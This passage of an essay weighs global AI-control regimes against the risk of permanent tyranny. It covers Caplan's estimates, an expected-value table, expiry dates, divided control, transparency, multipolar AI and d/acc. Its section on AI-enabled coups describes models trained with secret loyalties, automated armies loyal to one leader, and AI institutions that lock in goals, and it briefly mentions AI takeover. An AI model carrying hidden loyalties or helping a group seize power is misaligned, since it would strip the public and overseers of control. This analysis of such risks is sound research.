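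Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if it fell to one. These figures imply that he thought a single world state at most 20 percent likely, because 25 percent of any higher chance would exceed his overall 5 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk at roughly less than 1 percent, but it too warns that a totalitarian group could capture the bodies that monitor dangerous technology and enforce the rules.

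The historical evidence is thin. Caplan himself counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one event, because each part set off the next. He also notes that ordinary authoritarian governments, which demand obedience but don't try to remake people, have been quite durable even next to free countries. A permanent bad government might therefore be a dull one that most people could tolerate.

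Supporters of world government think critics exaggerate what people would give up. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which an inspector might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking, because the inspections may extend beyond freezers. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that under a world government, people could no longer escape policies they dislike by moving to another country.

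Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one than the present order does. Caplan agreed that a world government would probably start out democratic, but he worried about what it might become later, when no free country remained to help.

### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. When hardliners in Moscow tried to depose Gorbachev in August 1991, they failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, since a small group with enough capable AIs would not need anyone else's cooperation. They describe three ways it could happen:

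- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AIs that are loyal to the leader personally.
- Executives or engineers at an AI company train a secret loyalty into models that the army and the civil service later use.
- A few people keep the most capable AIs to themselves and use them to plan a coup, break into computers and design weapons.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also lists automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways one country, company or person could gain almost all power. It points out that a successful cyberattack on such an army could let the attacker take command of it, not just disable it.

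A world authority that used AI for policing would make the first kind of coup easier, because its leaders would already have a loyal automated police force and a legal reason to send it anywhere.

In 2008 Caplan doubted that any country could conquer the world through a breakthrough in AI, because modern communications would let others copy it too soon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to think the copying might still come too late. If economic growth keeps speeding up, a country that starts ahead pulls further ahead, even when its rivals follow the same path. Suppose an economy grows by 10 percent a year at first and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. A country one year ahead of its rival starts with 11 percent more output. After eight years it has twice as much, and less than a year later it has eleven times as much. Under steady growth, its lead would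 have stayed at about 11 percent. No economy could follow such a path for long, but even a short period of such growth might put the leader far enough ahead to conquer the others.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how someone who took power in a coup could keep it permanently. Human institutions change because their members die and their successors read the old rules differently. An institution made of AIs could store several digital copies of its goals and compare them. Suppose it keeps three copies of each digit, each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong each year, and it repairs any copy that disagrees with the other two. Any given digit would be lost only if two of its copies went wrong in the same year, and the chance of that happening over a million years is about three in a million. If the AIs disagreed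 about how to apply an old rule, they could restart a stored copy of the mind that wrote it and ask.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Those goals could be good, such as protecting a free constitution. The argument depends on people learning to build AIs that reliably keep the goals they are given. Building a friendly guardian requires the same ability, which could also let a tyrant rule permanently.

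A tyrant who tried this before anyone had that ability could lose everything to an AI takeover. One reader of the LessWrong post on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who seize power through AI have to trust it, and can't easily use other people to control it at the same time.

### Is tyranny worse than extinction?

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20 percent without a control regime and 5 percent with one, but the regime adds a 10 percent chance of permanent tyranny. Let the badness of extinction be 1 and the badness of permanent tyranny be k. The expected loss is 0.20 without the regime and 0.05 + 0.10k with it. The regime is worth having only if

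0.10k < 0.15, which means k < 1.5.

In other words, permanent tyranny must be less than 1.5 times as bad as extinction. This limit depends heavily on the other numbers. The last column of the table assumes a safer world in which the regime still removes three quarters of the extinction risk.

| Added chance of permanent tyranny | Highest acceptable k if extinction risk falls from 20% to 5% | Highest acceptable k if it falls from 4% to 1% |
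|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 3 |
| 5% | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 0.6 | 0.12 |

Every input is a guess. People disagree about the extinction risk because there is no record of past extinctions to go by. Caplan is also suspicious of high estimates because many problems that once seemed intolerable turned out to be better than the remedies. Countries that did nothing about poverty often grew rich, he argues, while some that declared total war on it starved. He fears that "overblown doomsday worries" will become the excuse for a world government. But he accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil.

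It is also unclear how much a regime that became tyrannical would reduce the risk of extinction. People under such governments are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Stalin's government built nuclear weapons very quickly. Caplan concludes that totalitarian governments are less likely to foresee a disaster but may deal better with one they take seriously.

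How much the regime adds to the chance of tyranny depends on what would happen without it. If AI-enabled coups are likely anyway, an agreement that stopped anyone from getting far ahead could make permanent tyranny less likely, so there would be no trade-off between preventing extinction and avoiding tyranny. Barnett and Scher take roughly this view, rating the risk of permanent bad government as lower under a halt than under an American race to build a guardian. Caplan was comparing a world government with a world of many competing countries, and that world looks safer if nobody in it is about to acquire an automated army.

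The value of k is a moral judgement. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will probably put it below 1, since most of them would survive the tyranny. Even under the Khmer Rouge, about three quarters of Cambodians survived. Someone who cares mainly about the long future may put it near 1, because either outcome could destroy nearly all of that future's value. If the tyranny kept enormous numbers of people in misery for millions of years, k could be far higher, and Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Under Turchin's definition of success, which requires only that some humans stay alive, k is zero.

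A tyranny that looks permanent may also fall. Someone who sets k at 2 for a truly permanent tyranny, but thinks a seemingly permanent one has an even chance of ending early enough to save most of the future, should use a figure of about 1 for the latter.

### Expiry dates, divided control and mutual inspection

An expiry date is the simplest safeguard, and Goertzel limited his AI Nanny to 200 years. Roman dictators originally had a six-month limit, which they generally respected for centuries, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Modern legislatures also find temporary powers hard to give up. In 2001 the United States Congress set expiry dates for 16 sections of the Patriot Act, a law that extended government surveillance, and in 2006 it made 14 permanent.

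An expiry date does not answer the objection by itself, because only someone stronger than the authority can make it give up power. The date is more useful early on, because it makes governments reconsider the authority's mandate while they can still refuse to renew it.

Dividing power among several bodies is a better protection. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann take the United States Constitution as a model in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with future technology. The framers wanted above all to avoid tyranny, so they set the branches of government against each other even though this made government slower. Peterson and colleagues think the Constitution kept most of its integrity for 150 years. Slavery was legal for about half of that time, so divided government can work as designed while millions of people live under tyranny.

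Divided control also depends on the bodies being independent. If three bodies must all consent to a seizure of power, and a plotter has a 10 percent chance of capturing each one independently, the chance of capturing all three is 0.1 percent. But if all three rely on AIs from one company, and there is a 5 percent chance that those AIs have a secret loyalty, the risk of a seizure is at least 5 percent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want independent experts to check AIs for secret loyalties and several parties to have access to the most capable systems. They also want developers to train AIs to refuse to help with a coup, which would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide now.

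Mutual inspection, as in *AI 2040*, withstands the objection best because it leaves separate governments in place. Citizens of one country can still see how people live in another, and a dictator in one does not control the rest. But inspectors who count chips have no reason to check how a government treats its people. Caplan points out that a few totalitarian states could be nearly as stable as one, as in Orwell's *1984*, where three of them keep each other in power by fighting. Governments that inspected each other's data centres could become similarly stable without fighting, each leaving the others to oppress their own citizens.

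### Letting everyone watch

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, proposed a different protection in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, the pictures go only to the police, while in the other, anyone can look through any public camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin expected cameras to spread whether or not people wanted them, and thought the public should make sure it could watch the powerful as closely as the powerful watched everyone else.

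This protects best against abuses that people can see and understand, such as police violence, bribery or a company that ignores safety rules. It could also expose a plot in a laboratory if a colleague or neighbour knew what to look for. Turchin thinks this kind of decentralised monitoring would deal with new dangers better than governments, which are slow to adapt. But he says its main weakness is that it can do little against people who keep their work secret or states that refuse to be watched. A government with a hidden weapons programme would not install the cameras. And a citizen who saw someone making a virus would still need a police force to stop it.

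Peterson and colleagues think Brin's system could restrain abuse but would destroy privacy. They prefer automatic monitors that reveal nothing to any human unless they detect something on a list agreed in advance. William Binney, a senior official at America's National Security Agency, started a somewhat similar surveillance system called ThinThread. It encrypted information about individuals and unlocked it only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked these protections.

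Peterson and colleagues admit that this kind of monitoring would be hard to extend to biological weapons. Today's surveillance has not stopped the worldwide trade in illegal drugs, and a secret weapons laboratory could use the same smugglers and hidden payments. They mention legalising drugs as one remedy, since it might take away most of the smugglers' business.

To defend against weapons made with advanced nanotechnology, they propose an active shield like those in Turchin's roadmap. It would be a network of machines that also watch each other and immediately disable any that malfunction. Anyone could examine the design, and all countries would switch it on at the same time. The network would have what they call an "effective monopoly of force". It would therefore be a central controller, even though it would not be in one place, and it would satisfy Bostrom's definition of a singleton.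 If its software contained a mistake, people might have no way to overrule it. They also see "no simple answer" to the danger that a country might finish first and attack, or that another country, fearing this, might attack it.

### Many AIs instead of one

Peterson and colleagues want many AI systems with different owners and purposes, so that none can dominate the others. They argue that if programmers can control an AI well enough to give it good goals, they can also stop it from taking over, and then share the technology widely. Nobody would have to work out what humanity as a whole wants. They compare the search for a perfectly good AI to the old search for a perfect king, which political thinkers dropped once they asked whether there had to be a king at all.

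They add that civilisation already contains entities more capable than any individual, such as corporations and governments, and has kept them in check fairly well. The comparison is weaker than it looks because these organisations consist of people who can resign, leak documents or refuse orders, and AI could remove that protection.

A group of AIs would protect well against one faulty system or one ambitious owner if the others were about equally capable and did not share the fault. It would protect much less well if one project pulled far ahead. Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that a sudden rise in capability is more likely than a slow one. In that case, their plan relies on the leading project to give away its advantage.

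It also requires much safer computers, since otherwise the most capable AI could break into the rest. Peterson and colleagues describe one program, seL4, that forms the core of an operating system and comes with a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified. A cleverer attacker can't defeat a correct proof, but can look for something it leaves out, such as a flaw in the chip. Adoption is the larger problem. They say companies are very unlikely to adopt a secure method widely if it costs even 3 percent more, and chips that people could fully trust would reduce performance at least tenfold.

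Even if the AIs kept each other in check, people might have no power over them. Peterson and colleagues think human work could become nearly worthless, leaving most people with nothing to trade. They propose giving everyone alive on a chosen day an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, with most of it held in trust at first. A person who owned part of an asteroid would still depend on somebody to enforce the claim.

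### Defences that work without finding the attacker

Differential technological development avoids much of the problem of secrecy, because an air filter removes a virus whether or not anyone knows who released it. If each infected person would normally infect three others, filters, masks and vaccines that prevent more than two thirds of infections make the outbreak shrink. For a virus as contagious as measles, where each case can cause about fifteen more, they have to prevent more than 93 percent. That would be hard, but air filters don't give anyone the power to rule the world, and governments and charities can pay for the work without anyone's permission.

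Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expanded this idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) as d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, including protection against disease, secure software, tools for judging information, and local supplies of energy and food. He argues, partly on political grounds, that people who are easy to attack want a strong protector, who may then oppress them, while small communities in places that are easy to defend, such as the mountains of Switzerland, can stay free without one.

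This approach covers pandemics, cyberattacks and supply failures fairly well. It offers little against a large nuclear war, because a missile shield that stops most warheads still lets some through and may encourage the other side to build more. Mirror bacteria would also be a problem, because filters could protect people indoors but not forests or wheat fields.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar position from a much less alarming view of AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares non-proliferation with resilience. Non-proliferation means keeping powerful AI in a few hands, for example by licensing developers or restricting models that anyone can download. Resilience means making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think non-proliferation will get harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper to build. They also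 think it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed, because nobody else would have prepared. They would rather improve defences at the point of attack, such as email filters that catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They also favour protecting whistleblowers and requiring incidents to be reported.

Resilience works best against harms that society can survive and learn from, such as fraud, most cyberattacks and small outbreaks. It cannot help if the first disaster kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is unlikely to cause such a disaster, partly because they expect people and businesses to take decades to put it to significant use. The rapid automation of research at OpenAI and Anthropic does not refute that expectation, since inventing a technology is different from using it throughout an economy. But a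 superintelligence that could act for itself would not have to wait for businesses to adopt it, and society might then have months to prepare instead of decades.

Buterin takes that possibility more seriously. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested first making AI developers and users legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies signed a new authorisation every week. Each authorisation would cover all the chips at once, so no country could switch off its rivals' chips and keep its own running. The three bodies would have a great deal of power, but only to stop the chips, which is much harder to turn into a dictatorship than a worldwide police force. Like any control on chips,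 the scheme would not stop a project that ran on older or hidden ones.
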